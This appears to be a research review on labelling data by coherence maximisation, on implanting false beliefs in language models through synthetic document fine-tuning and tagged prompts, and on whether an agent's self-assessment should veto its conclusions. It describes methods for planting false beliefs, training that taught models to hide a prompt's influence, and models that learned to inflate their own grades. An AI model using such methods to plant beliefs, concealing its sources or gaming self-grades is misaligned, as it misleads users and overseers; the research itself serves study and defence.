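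## Labelling data by making a model's answers fit together

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) compares a model's answers to different questions, whereas majority voting compares its answers to the same question. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced ICM as a way to label training data without correct answers or human judgements. The method starts with a pretrained model that hasn't been fine-tuned and a collection of claims such as "this solution to the maths problem is correct". It then searches for the set of true and false labels that fits together best according to the model.

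### How the search works

ICM gives a set of labels, D, the score

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from the rest. The software hides one label, shows the model all the other labelled claims, and records the logarithm of the probability the model gives the hidden label. It repeats this for every label and adds up the results. I(D) counts logical conflicts, such as a "true" label on two different answers to the same arithmetic problem. α sets the relative weight of P(D) and I(D).

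Scoring labels only by how well the model predicts them could favour a useless set. Suppose there are 100 claims, in 50 contradictory pairs, and every claim is labelled "true". Given 99 of these labels, a model will confidently predict that the last one is "true". If it gives each label a probability of 99%, P(D) is 100 × ln 0.99, or about −1. Half the correct labels are "true" and half are "false", which makes them harder to predict. If the model gives each of those a probability of 90%, P(D) is about −10.5, so the uniform set scores higher.

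The uniform set has 50 conflicts and the correct set has none, but the penalty may be too small to matter. Wen and colleagues start with α at 50, and their formula counts each conflict twice. The uniform set would then score about −150 and the correct one about −527. ICM therefore also repairs conflicts during the search:

1. Choose a few claims, typically eight, and label them at random.
2. Choose another claim, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
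3. If two labels now conflict, try every consistent way of labelling that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the score of the whole set. If it lowers the score by d, keep it anyway with probability exp(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on.
5. Return to step 2.

Accepting some worse scores lets the search escape from a set of labels that no single change would improve. T starts at 10, so the search has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5. By the thousandth step, T is about 1.3 and the chance is 2%. The search can also revise its early labels. When Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell only moderately.

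They illustrate the score with four claims. One says that lying is more harmless than honesty, another that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the other two say the reverse. Exactly one claim in each opposing pair must be labelled true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. A model that has learned what "harmless" means will predict that someone who approves of honesty also approves of correct code, so the two sets that approve of only one of them score badly. It also assigns a higher probability to approval of honesty and correct code than to approval of lying and cheating. The final choice of labels therefore depends on what the model learned "harmless" to mean.

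### Results

Wen and colleagues used ICM to label three datasets, then fine-tuned Llama models on the labels. The models had to judge solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), tell correct answers from misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca).

| Task | Accuracy with ICM's labels | With reference labels | With labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
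| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

The reference labels for Alpaca came from one person per item, and the test used the majority view of four people. Without training or examples, the same models scored between 48% and 60%. On another task, guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, ICM scored about 80%, compared with 60% for human annotators.

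The team also used ICM with a much larger model, the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, to label 5,000 pairs of replies. They trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train an assistant. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus gave this assistant about the same average score as an assistant trained with human labels. The assistant trained with ICM labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

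That comparison is less direct than the others, because the grades came from another trained model. When Wen and colleagues tested the Sonnet reward models directly, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average. On two difficult sets of questions, it scored 66%, while most of the other reward models were close to chance.

ICM did no better than guessing on a task that the team designed to defeat it. They imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked a model to judge which of two poems was better. ICM can bring out only standards that the model already has. Nothing in the model's idea of a good poem involves the sun, so comparing its judgements could not reveal the preference.

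### How much of the gain comes from coherence

Labelled examples in a prompt can help a model even if the labels are random, because the examples show it what the task is. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, found that random labels alone closed 53% to 93% of the gap between a model with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. They then tried a procedure in which the model labels some claims, software removes conflicts, and the results become the examples for the next round. This closed 83% to 100% of the gap without calculating ICM's score.

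Increasing the training set from about 2,000 items to about 30,000 raised accuracy by roughly ten more percentage points with correct labels, but mostly brought no further improvement with the model's own labels. In some runs with the model's own labels, accuracy fell to between 50% and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues think that larger training runs with correct labels teach a model something new, which its own labels cannot do.

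They also found a flaw in the TruthfulQA experiment. For a question about the biggest European city that does not host its national government, the candidate answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all of which are wrong. The consistency rule required answers with the same correct label to receive the same label, so the search had to label all four true or all four false. Because the answers contradict one another, "all false" was the obvious choice. The rule thus leaked information from the correct labels, so ICM's 90.9% is not a fully unsupervised result.

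Shrivastava and colleagues also could not reproduce the Alpaca result with the original code and settings. Label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 items. Finding the peak would have required correct labels, as in majority-vote training.

Wen and colleagues found better evidence that coherence matters when they compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random. Models learned more from ICM's labels. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reports the same result on four other datasets, with a difference of about eight percentage points on two collections of opinion surveys. The errors in ICM's labels probably follow a pattern, so the whole set points to one concept, while random errors obscure it. But coherent labels should also make a wrong concept easier to learn.

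### Coherence as joint probability

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm, in base 2, of the probability that a model gives to all of them together:

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + … = log₂ P(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the answers to n questions. ICM's score differs slightly because it predicts each answer from all the others, not only the earlier ones.

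Their example concerns which sauce people eat with burgers and with fries. Suppose a model gives the possible pairs these probabilities:

| | Mayonnaise on burgers | Mustard on burgers | Other on burgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise with fries | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ketchup with fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Other with fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

If the model answers each question separately, it will not choose mayonnaise, because mayonnaise has a probability of 0.3 for each food, while mustard has 0.35 for burgers and ketchup has 0.35 for fries. But mustard for burgers and ketchup for fries have a joint probability of 0.175 and a coherence of −2.51. Mayonnaise for both foods has a joint probability of 0.3 and a coherence of −1.74, so it is the better joint answer.

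Under this definition, a more coherent set is always more probable according to the model, so the definition avoids the impossibility results about coherence and truth. Whether the set is also more likely to be true depends on whether the model's probabilities are a good guide to the truth.

Qiu and colleagues express that dependence as a guarantee. Suppose we have correct labels for N randomly chosen questions, and we pick the set of answers that best combines accuracy on those questions with coherence. Then, with probability 1 − δ,

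accuracy ≥ 1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N]

where G = −2χ(true answers) + log₂ e

When the model assigns a higher probability to the complete set of true answers, G is smaller and the guaranteed accuracy is higher. With 1,000 labels and δ at 5%, accuracy is at least 77% if the true answers have a coherence of −10, and at least 36% if they have a coherence of −100. At −250, the formula gives no guarantee.

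That requirement is demanding. If a model assigns each true answer a probability of 95% given the earlier ones, the coherence of 10,000 true answers is about −740. The formula is therefore more useful for showing what accuracy depends on than for predicting it.

The guarantee also assumes N correct labels, and ICM uses none. Qiu and colleagues conjecture, with an informal argument, that the pretraining text plays a similar role to those labels, because the model's probabilities already reflect it. They do prove that the best available approximation to the source of the data, in practice a pretrained model, gives the highest lower bound on worst-case accuracy. They note that a method with the highest such bound may still do worse than others on ordinary problems.

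### Experiments and over-optimization

Qiu and colleagues search for coherent answers by repeatedly taking one question, or a batch of them, and sampling new answers given the answers to other questions. They tried this with a small Llama model on 100 school maths problems at a time. After 40 rounds, its average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. In a second set of runs, accuracy on problems not included in the search rose from about 30% to between 38% and 40%.

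In another experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to groups of about five related maths problems, and others meant to be wrong but convincing. A far smaller model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones. But when the team measured how much more probable the solutions in a group were together than separately, the honest ones scored higher. This suggests that comparing answers can expose errors that a weak judge misses when it sees each answer alone. However, GPT-5 was asked to write the deceptive solutions, and a model that sincerely applies a faulty standard might produce wrong solutions that fit together well.

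Pushing coherence too far caused problems. In early runs, the small Llama model sometimes collapsed into a narrow range of answers, so the researchers drew half of the new samples without the latest answers as context. Text also became unnatural after many rounds. The researchers call this over-optimization, meaning that the search keeps raising the score after higher scores stop matching what people want.

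The oddest case involved 12 science questions and four emotional messages, such as one from someone who had just lost a job. Over 2,048 rounds, Claude 3.5 Haiku's science answers drifted towards the style of its replies to the emotional messages, and it ended up describing photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation". The researchers say they chose a set-up that showed the effect clearly, and that two other set-ups gave less consistent results. A single style makes the answers easier to predict from one another, but it has nothing to do with whether they are true.

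### When the false answers fit together better

The migraine example from the start shows how such a search can replace true answers with false ones. Suppose a model has to say whether two herbal extracts work. Each has one positive study without a comparison group, and neither works. In the text the model learned from, 80% of writers accept one positive study as enough and 20% demand a comparison group. Each writer follows their own rule 90% of the time. If the model has learned these proportions, it gives the answers these probabilities:

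| Answers | Right answers | Joint probability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both extracts work | 0 of 2 | 0.65 | −0.62 |
| Only the first works | 1 of 2 | 0.09 | −3.47 |
| Only the second works | 1 of 2 | 0.09 | −3.47 |
| Neither works | 2 of 2 | 0.17 | −2.56 |

For example, the probability that both work is 0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.1², or 0.65.

Suppose the search starts with both answers right. When it samples a new answer for one extract, there is a 35% chance that the answer changes to "works". If it then resamples the other answer, there is an 88% chance that it changes too. Once both are wrong, each new sample has only a 12% chance of correcting one. In the long run, the search spends 65% of its time on the false pair and 17% on the true one. Squaring the probabilities before sampling, which favours coherent answers more strongly, changes those figures to 90% and 6%.

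More questions of the same kind would not help, because the search selects the more common rule. With ten such extracts, ten wrong answers are four times as probable as ten right ones, which is the ratio of the two groups of writers.

Qiu and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that pretraining makes most coherent falsehoods improbable, because they contradict something else in a huge body of text. To see how that might work, suppose the example includes a third question, about homeopathic pills that seemed to help in a similar study, and the model's knowledge of chemistry fixes the answer at "no". The common rule predicts "yes", so this answer counts against it. The two right answers about the extracts are now 2.2 times as probable as the two wrong ones.

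The reply is persuasive where a faulty standard has many consequences that the model can check against independent knowledge. It is much weaker where the standard has few such consequences or also shaped the knowledge that should contradict it. Qiu and colleagues accept that the search may settle on a falsehood if the true answers are no more coherent than the model's average response. They also note that mistaken ideologies have usually failed because they conflicted with new observations, which a model doesn't receive when it only rearranges its own answers.

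### Stress tests

How often this happens in practice depends on whether something else is more noticeable to the model than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets to test this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They did not run ICM itself, which is slow, but they tested a faster procedure that feeds a model's labels back to it as examples. They also tested small programs that search the model's internal activity for a sign of truth.

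In one test, the model had to choose the correct solution to a maths problem from two options. The researchers added a sentence saying that a professor had given a particular answer, which they picked at random from the two solutions. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually lowered it by less than five points, and changing the tense by less than two. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion had a larger effect because it is more noticeable to the model.

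Another test used political statements that fact-checkers had rated. Although the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, all but one type of method produced labels that agreed more closely with whether it was left-wing. Political leaning is also a coherent way to sort such statements, so the search for a consistent pattern found it even though the model could have used a better standard, factual correctness.

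The researchers also mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct label. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions, but the methods were about equally confident about both. A summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that the procedure closest to ICM labelled all the politically liberal answers as correct.

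Combining several methods, or adding training on easy questions with known answers, helped in some tests but not reliably. The experiments used Llama models with 8 or 70 billion weights, which had to judge each claim without first writing out any reasoning, so stronger models may resist some of these distractions. The researchers could measure these failures because they had the correct labels for their test questions. They warn that developers would have no such labels where they most need these methods, such as in detecting an AI that breaks the law in ways people would not notice, and that a failure there could stay hidden until it did serious harm.

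## Models asked to find a false belief that training gave them

Researchers can test self-audit directly by training a model to accept a falsehood of their choosing and then asking the model to find it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 claims, ranging from a plausible referendum result to the idea that 2 + 2 has different answers in different places. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on documents that another model wrote as though the claim were true. For each claim, they took these steps:

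1. They prepared a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, with evidence for it and some of its consequences.
2. A language model turned this description into about 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents, and revised them.
3. The team mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on the whole collection.

The web pages and a short tag at the top of each synthetic document made the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

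Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model treats an implanted claim as knowledge or merely repeats it. They define belief depth as how far an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. They measured whether the model used the claim in related tasks, whether it maintained the claim under scrutiny, and whether its internal activity resembled its response to true statements. The models generally used the claims in related tasks. For example, they taught one model that cakes bake at 450°F (232°C) instead of 350°F (177°C), then asked it to write oven software and estimate bakeries' maintenance budgets.

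### Three ways to make a model doubt itself

To test whether models could find the falsehood, the researchers told them that they had just been trained on something false and asked them to reason from first principles and answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". This only slightly reduced the share of answers consistent with the false claim. One model had been trained on the false claim that Kansas voters removed abortion rights from their state constitution in August 2022, but 59% voted against doing so. After the warning, the model repeated the false result and attributed it to "verified information".

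The team also asked models to criticise a text that made the claim. The Kansas model received one of its own answers, with a note that a different model with false beliefs had written it. The Kansas model questioned one detail of the false story, that courts were still blocking a six-week abortion ban, but again concluded that the amendment had passed.

In another test, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim for four turns. The trained models mostly held their position and often replied with supporting details from the synthetic documents. But the Kansas debate was a weak test, because Claude argued that a 52–48% result was too narrow to change the law immediately. An amendment that passes narrowly still passes, so the trained model had good reason to reject the argument.

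These checks could find a false belief, but they worked much better when it came from a prompt than when it came from training. Slocum and colleagues also gave the original model the same claims in a persuasive prompt, without any training. That model used the claims in related tasks too, but it often abandoned them when told to doubt itself. In the Kansas case, it recalled the real result.

### Why absurd claims fared worse

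The results depended heavily on how plausible the claim was:

| Type of claim | Number | Example | Result of scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Belief often gave way, especially when the model criticised a text |
| Technical falsehood | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Belief mostly survived |
| False event before the model's training data ended | 5 | Kansas removed abortion rights in 2022 | Belief mostly survived |
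| False event after the data ended | 5 | The United States dropped its April 2025 tariffs within days | Belief mostly survived |

The last group is weak evidence about whether a model can audit its own beliefs. The model had no information about what really happened, so it could not have found the falsehood even with perfect reasoning. Many of the real events were also surprising, which made the false versions seem plausible from the start.

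An absurd claim conflicts with much of what the model has already learned. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, doubling the distance would cut the force to an eighth instead of a quarter, and the slightest disturbance would send a planet spiralling into the sun or out into space. A model that has learned about stable orbits therefore has evidence against the false law. The Kansas result has far fewer consequences that a model could check.

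Slocum and colleagues measured plausibility by having the original model choose between the true and false answers before training. The probability it assigned to the false answer accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most of their later tests. The same model's ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, were a weaker predictor of how easily it would accept the claim.

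The model trained to believe the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when criticising a text that contained it. The model had therefore kept the knowledge it needed to reject the law. In such a case, criticising a finished solution could expose an error that solving the problem again would repeat. Telling a model that another model had written the text also sometimes helped, which fits Tsui's finding that models overlook errors in their own replies.

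Training may often leave a false belief in conflict with related beliefs. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that implanting a belief in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model left unrelated beliefs mostly stable but did not always change related ones much. An audit could look for these conflicts.

A model can find a conflict and still not correct its belief. When Slocum and colleagues pointed out established facts that contradicted an implanted claim, the models often defended the claim with vague remarks about the need for a "nuanced understanding". A simulated web search that returned a full account of the truth was much more effective. But a search that returned the false account also strongly affected the original model, which had known the truth. The models were responding to authoritative text whether or not it was true, so the correction worked only because the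 researchers had supplied the right account.

### More time to reason

A longer review might be expected to uncover more. Slocum and colleagues tested this on the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, with six implanted claims: two absurd, two technical and two about events before its training data ended. They varied the amount of reasoning in four ways:

- They asked for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thought.
- They gave instructions for increasingly rigorous analysis.
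- They asked it to think for anything from five seconds to a full working day.
- They enforced an exact number of tokens by cutting the reasoning short or preventing it from ending.

Each time, the team told the model to consider how reliable its knowledge was and whether it contradicted other facts. More reasoning made almost no difference to the implanted beliefs. The team stopped at 1,200 tokens because the model just repeated itself beyond that.

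In Slocum and colleagues' example about cakes, the model reasoned for nearly 1,000 tokens. It mentioned the correct temperature, 350°F, as common advice, compared it with the false one, 450°F, and chose 450°F.

Models switched between the false belief and the true one during their reasoning in no more than 10% of cases. They usually switched from false to true on absurd claims, but from true to false on more plausible ones. The researchers suggest that training in reasoning gives models little incentive to question deeply held beliefs. If so, better training might help, and the experiment does not show that reasoning can't correct such beliefs.

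### Naming the false belief

The tests so far direct the model to the right subject. In a general audit, the model would have to find the subject itself, so Slocum and colleagues also asked models which false information they had recently been trained on. Some models trained on synthetic documents alone could name it. But they mentioned the same claim about as often when the researchers told them the recent information was true, so they had noticed a prominent topic without recognizing that the claim was false. Adding the web pages and tags made models much less likely to name the claim.

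Asking for "surprising beliefs" worked better because the synthetic documents often described the claims as surprising. A second model could also help identify an implanted claim in a four-turn conversation, without knowing the subject in advance. These methods help an auditor decide where to look, but someone still has to determine whether the belief is false.

### What made the documents persuasive

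Slocum and colleagues began with documents that were vague, sometimes contradicted the false story and contained obvious placeholders for names. They had Claude improve one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent with the story and having them support it more directly greatly strengthened the model's belief in it, while making them look realistic had much less effect.

The apparent credibility of the sources also mattered little. Replacing fictional experts and institutions with well-known ones made no difference, and neither did removing them. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Krasheninnikov and colleagues had found that a model gave more weight to text with a marker of accuracy, but that marker had appeared with accurate definitions earlier in training. The experiment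 with synthetic documents had no earlier stage that paired famous names with accurate text.

The team also put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. When asked to judge these documents, the model applied a sound standard and recognised that they were untrustworthy, but training on them still implanted the more plausible claims about as well as it did without the notice.

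Training on the documents may also have changed how the model judged them. After training, models rated documents about the implanted claim as more realistic than the original model did. For some plausible claims, they rated these documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages. Familiarity with the subject could explain the higher ratings, but a model checking where a false belief came from might still find the source more convincing because it had already learned from it.

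### Looking inside the model

A linear probe is a small program that learns to recognise a property, such as truth, from a model's internal activity. Slocum and colleagues trained one on 200 true and false statements of general knowledge. For all but the most absurd implanted claims, it usually classified the false version as true and the true version as false. It made similar mistakes about claims that came from a prompt, although the model tended to abandon those beliefs when questioned. The probe classifying a claim as true therefore does not show that the model will keep believing it under questioning.

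They also designed a stricter test, called adversarial probing. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects on which it had received no special training. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all the false events dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated before.

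The researchers caution that a model may represent a claim differently from its other knowledge and still believe it. They found that the probe relied on signs of falsehood, but also on signs that a situation was hypothetical and on how ordinary something seemed. The synthetic documents contained many more words expressing surprise than normal web text, so the probe may partly have recognised their style. Similarly, a person may remember learning something from a strange book and still believe it.

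The adversarial probe also needed labels from people who knew which claims were false. Comparing a model with its earlier version is another way to find an implanted belief. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested this kind of comparison on models with implanted falsehoods, including the one about cakes. The difference can reveal what the new training was about, but a model reviewing its own answer has no earlier version to compare itself with.

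*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also warns that a model may be playing a role or may hold a belief only in some contexts. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against role-play. They compared a model told to pretend that a claim was true with a model trained to believe it, in situations where a false answer would cause real harm. The pretending model gave up the claim much more often when it was a technical falsehood or concerned events before the end of the model's training data. The inverse-cube example shows that dependence on context is harder to rule out.

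### False facts in the prompt, and stronger models

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) reported a method for making a model believe new falsehoods without retraining it each time. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, with each claim in a special tag before the document. They then put a new false claim in the tag and asked questions about it. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the tag or prompt as its source. On simple questions, the proportion of answers counted as belief rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000.

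These beliefs held up less well under challenge than those of models trained on one claim each, but some survived. One model trained on a false founding date for Netflix insisted the date was accurate even after the user twice said that reliable sources contradicted it.

Sutradhar and Roger also used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activity in the middle of a network into words. False claims brought up words such as "false" and "wrong" in the original model but rarely in the trained one, so the lens showed no sign that the trained model secretly rejected the claims. Training had also rewarded some versions for not mentioning the tag, even in their reasoning. The researchers warn that this could teach a model to hide the prompt's influence without believing the claim any more deeply.

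Larger models have given mixed results. After training on 1,000 or more tagged claims, Qwen3.6-27B acted on them about 90% of the time. It did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time, so its answers usually gave a reviewer a clue to where the claim came from. Slocum and colleagues tested ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning on models from 1 billion to 72 billion weights and found that larger models held implanted beliefs at least as firmly as smaller ones. GPT-4.1, the most capable model they tested, also accepted the claims readily. Giving a Llama model a full description of the technique did not weaken its beliefs.

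None of these models is close to the strongest available in late 2026. Sutradhar and Roger expect that more capable models could be harder to convince, because they have firmer prior knowledge and may be better at noticing claims that conflict with it.

### From false facts to faulty standards

Slocum and colleagues implanted isolated facts rather than a rule for judging evidence, and they list connected systems of belief and beliefs about values as open problems. The tagged prompts come closer to implanting such a rule, since the models learned to treat whatever appeared in the tag as established knowledge and applied this rule to new claims. But Sutradhar and Roger challenged the models on individual claims and did not ask them whether the rule was sound.

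Training of this kind can change more than a model's factual beliefs. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the values their developers intended them to have. Two models with identical later training could then adopt different values, depending on the documents. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training on political conversations had less effect on questions further from the training topic, but still changed results on a test of gender bias. Developers could therefore probably implant a faulty standard of evidence, though whether the model could find it is a separate question.

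A faulty standard of evidence might be easier to find than a false fact because it has more consequences that can conflict with the model's other knowledge. But the model may use that same standard to decide which of the conflicting claims to reject. The Kansas model did not have that problem because nobody had trained it to use a bad rule for judging election results.

The experiments also gave the audit some help it would not normally have. The researchers added the falsehood late, to a model that already had a great deal of accurate knowledge, and often told the model that something was wrong. A standard absorbed throughout pretraining could have influenced much more of that knowledge, and people might not know to warn the model about it. On the other hand, training on 40,000 documents that promote a single claim is unusually concentrated, and a habit learned from scattered examples might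 be easier to remove.

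## When a model's conclusion and its self-assessment conflict

Suppose an AI agent is looking for security flaws in a software library. It traces how one function handles input from an untrusted user and concludes, by sound reasoning, that an attacker could use the function to run forbidden commands. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. The evaluator doesn't point to any mistake, and this time the warning is wrong. In assessing its own reasoning, the agent accepts the warning, with good reason, but it still believes that the flaw exists.

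The philosopher Eno Agolli uses this case to ask whether a self-correcting system should always drop a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects. Philosophers call an agent epistemically akratic if it believes something while also believing that its evidence doesn't justify the belief. The term comes from akrasia, the Greek word for acting against one's better judgement. Developers could try to prevent akrasia with a veto that withdraws every conclusion the self-assessment rejects. They could also reward the agent during training whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree.

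### Three views of what should give way

The library's source code is evidence about the flaw, while the warning is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about the agent's reasoning. Philosophers disagree about what to do when higher-order evidence is misleading.

Christensen, Sophie Horowitz and others defend defeat views, on which the warning cancels the justification the code provided, so the agent should give up its belief. Their main argument is that an agent allowed to keep both attitudes could reason that the flaw exists, that its evidence doesn't support this, and that its evidence must therefore be misleading in this case. It could then dismiss any warning by relying on the conclusion in doubt, which Christensen's Independence principle forbids.

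Titelbaum defends the right-reason view, on which the agent should keep the conclusion and revise the self-assessment. He agrees that no rational agent both holds a conclusion and judges that the evidence doesn't support it, but argues that a mistake about what rationality requires is always irrational. In the software case, the code does support the conclusion, so the agent is wrong to judge that it doesn't. This verdict is correct, but it gives the agent little practical help, because the agent can't tell a misleading warning from an accurate one.

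Level-splitting views, which Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and others have developed, allow the agent to keep both its conclusion and its self-assessment. On these views, the code justifies the belief that the flaw exists, and the warning justifies the mistaken judgement that this belief is unjustified.

Even if akrasia is always irrational, then, it doesn't follow that the belief is what should be given up. Agolli finds a better argument for the veto in Lasonen-Aarnio's work. Lasonen-Aarnio holds that someone who ignores a misleading warning may have a justified belief and still deserve criticism, because ignoring such warnings is a bad habit when most of them are right. Ignoring only the misleading ones would be a better habit, but people can't normally acquire it. Climbers, for example, can't double-check their equipment only when they have made an error, because they would have to respond to an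 error they hadn't noticed.

Agolli replies that an AI agent might have this sensitivity, because the process that decides whether to keep a conclusion could use an internal signal of sound reasoning that is not available to the self-assessment.

### A thousand warnings

Agolli imagines 1,000 conclusions that have each received a warning. The reasoning was sound in 100 cases, so those conclusions are well founded and the warnings are wrong. The other 900 warnings are right. Keeping a well-founded conclusion earns one point, keeping an ill-founded one loses one point, and dropping a conclusion scores zero.

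An agent that keeps every conclusion scores 100 − 900 = −800, and one that drops them all scores 0. The veto's defenders are right about an agent with no further information. But suppose the agent has an internal signal that appears in 95% of the well-founded cases and 5% of the ill-founded ones. If it keeps only the conclusions with the signal, it keeps 95 of the 100 well-founded ones and 45 of the 900 ill-founded ones, and scores 95 − 45 = +50.

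The self-assessment can't use the signal, but it has information of its own, such as the result of a fallible check on the disputed step. It approves a conclusion if the check is favourable and rejects it otherwise.

| Internal signal | Check | Well founded | Ill founded | Agent | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 | Keeps | Approves |
| Present | Not favourable | 57 | 44 | Keeps | Rejects |
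| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 | Drops | Approves |
| Absent | Not favourable | 3 | 836 | Drops | Rejects |

The self-assessment is right in 920 cases, since it approves 40 well-founded conclusions and rejects 880 ill-founded ones. But a veto takes effect only in the 101 cases where the agent keeps a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those. The veto would therefore lower the agent's score from 50 to 37.

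Bayes' theorem explains how such a reliable self-assessment can do so badly. Of the 940 conclusions it rejects, 60 are well founded and 880 are not, so a rejection is nearly always correct. The signal is 19 times as likely to accompany sound reasoning as unsound reasoning, so its presence raises the odds that a rejected conclusion is well founded from 60:880 to 57:44. In most of the cases the self-assessment gets right, the agent would have dropped the conclusion anyway.

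The result holds only if the signal is very good. If the signal were present in 90% of the well-founded cases and 10% of the ill-founded ones, following it would score 90 − 90 = 0, no better than dropping every conclusion. The agent and its self-assessment would then disagree about 54 well-founded conclusions and 88 ill-founded ones, and the veto would be an improvement.

### Why agreement doesn't show which side improved

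Agolli compares the software agent with an auditing agent that finds two ledger entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice. Identifiers in this ledger aren't unique, and nothing else supports the conclusion. The auditing agent correctly rejects the conclusion in its self-assessment but still keeps it. Although both agents are akratic, the auditing agent should drop its conclusion, whereas the software agent needs a better self-assessment.

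The number of conflicts does not show which repair an agent needs. Agolli shows this with two agents that each receive 1,000 warnings, 900 of them correct. Each agent keeps 140 conclusions, and its self-assessment rejects all 1,000.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Well-founded conclusions among the 140 kept | 95 | 45 |
| Score for keeping conclusions | +50 | −50 |
| Score after a veto | 0 | 0 |
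| Correct self-assessments | 900 | 900 |
| Correct self-assessments if they copy the agent's decisions | 950 | 850 |

The veto harms the first agent and helps the second. The echo, Agolli's term for making the self-assessment approve whatever the agent keeps, has the reverse effect. Both changes produce perfect agreement, so training that rewards agreement would reward either change in either agent. To find out which change was an improvement, developers would have to know which conclusions were well founded.

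No experiment has rewarded agreement between a model's conclusions and its self-assessments in exactly this way, but in related experiments both have become less accurate. When GPT-3.5 revised its maths answers based on its own review, it spoiled more correct answers than it fixed wrong ones. Models that Africa and Ting trained on the models' own grades learned to inflate those grades. More conflict can also be a sign of progress. If the auditing agent's self-assessment had previously missed the problem with the identifiers, learning to spot it would create a new disagreement.

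### Checking without withdrawing

Agolli proposes that a negative self-assessment should lead an agent to examine a conclusion more closely, but not to withdraw it automatically. The self-assessment should be allowed to force withdrawal only if there is evidence that this helps the agent choose better among the conclusions it would otherwise keep.

The thousand warnings show why the rejections are still useful. Of the conclusions that the agent keeps, 44% of those the self-assessment rejects are ill founded, compared with 3% of those it approves. Suppose the agent now has to report its conclusions to other investigators. Each well-founded report earns a point and each ill-founded one loses a point. For 0.2 points, the agent can have a conclusion verified first and suppress it if it is ill founded. The results for the 140 conclusions that it keeps are as follows:

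| What the agent reports | Score |
|---|---|
| Only the conclusions its self-assessment approves | 37 |
| Everything, unchecked | 50 |
| Everything, after verifying all 140 | 67 |
| Everything, after verifying only the 101 rejected ones | 73.8 |

In the last two rows, the agent suppresses whatever fails verification. Under the best policy, the agent keeps conclusions that its self-assessment rejects and uses the rejections to decide what to verify, so it remains akratic until the verification is done. An agent could also label a disputed finding as such, or postpone an irreversible action.

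The example assumes that verification always gives the right answer. Agolli says verification must do more than repeat the method that produced the conclusion.

Agolli would also give the self-assessment the information it lacks, either by letting it use the signal or by giving it a record of how often the agent has been right to keep a conclusion after a warning. Learning from this record isn't bootstrapping, as long as someone compiled it by comparing the agent's decisions with the facts. The self-assessment should still have its own checks, because it adds no information if it only repeats the agent's decision.

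### Do models have such a signal?

For Agolli's argument to hold, an agent must contain a signal that it uses when deciding whether to keep a conclusion but can't use when assessing itself. In an encouraging early study of self-assessment, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that language models were fairly well calibrated when asked whether their own answers were true.

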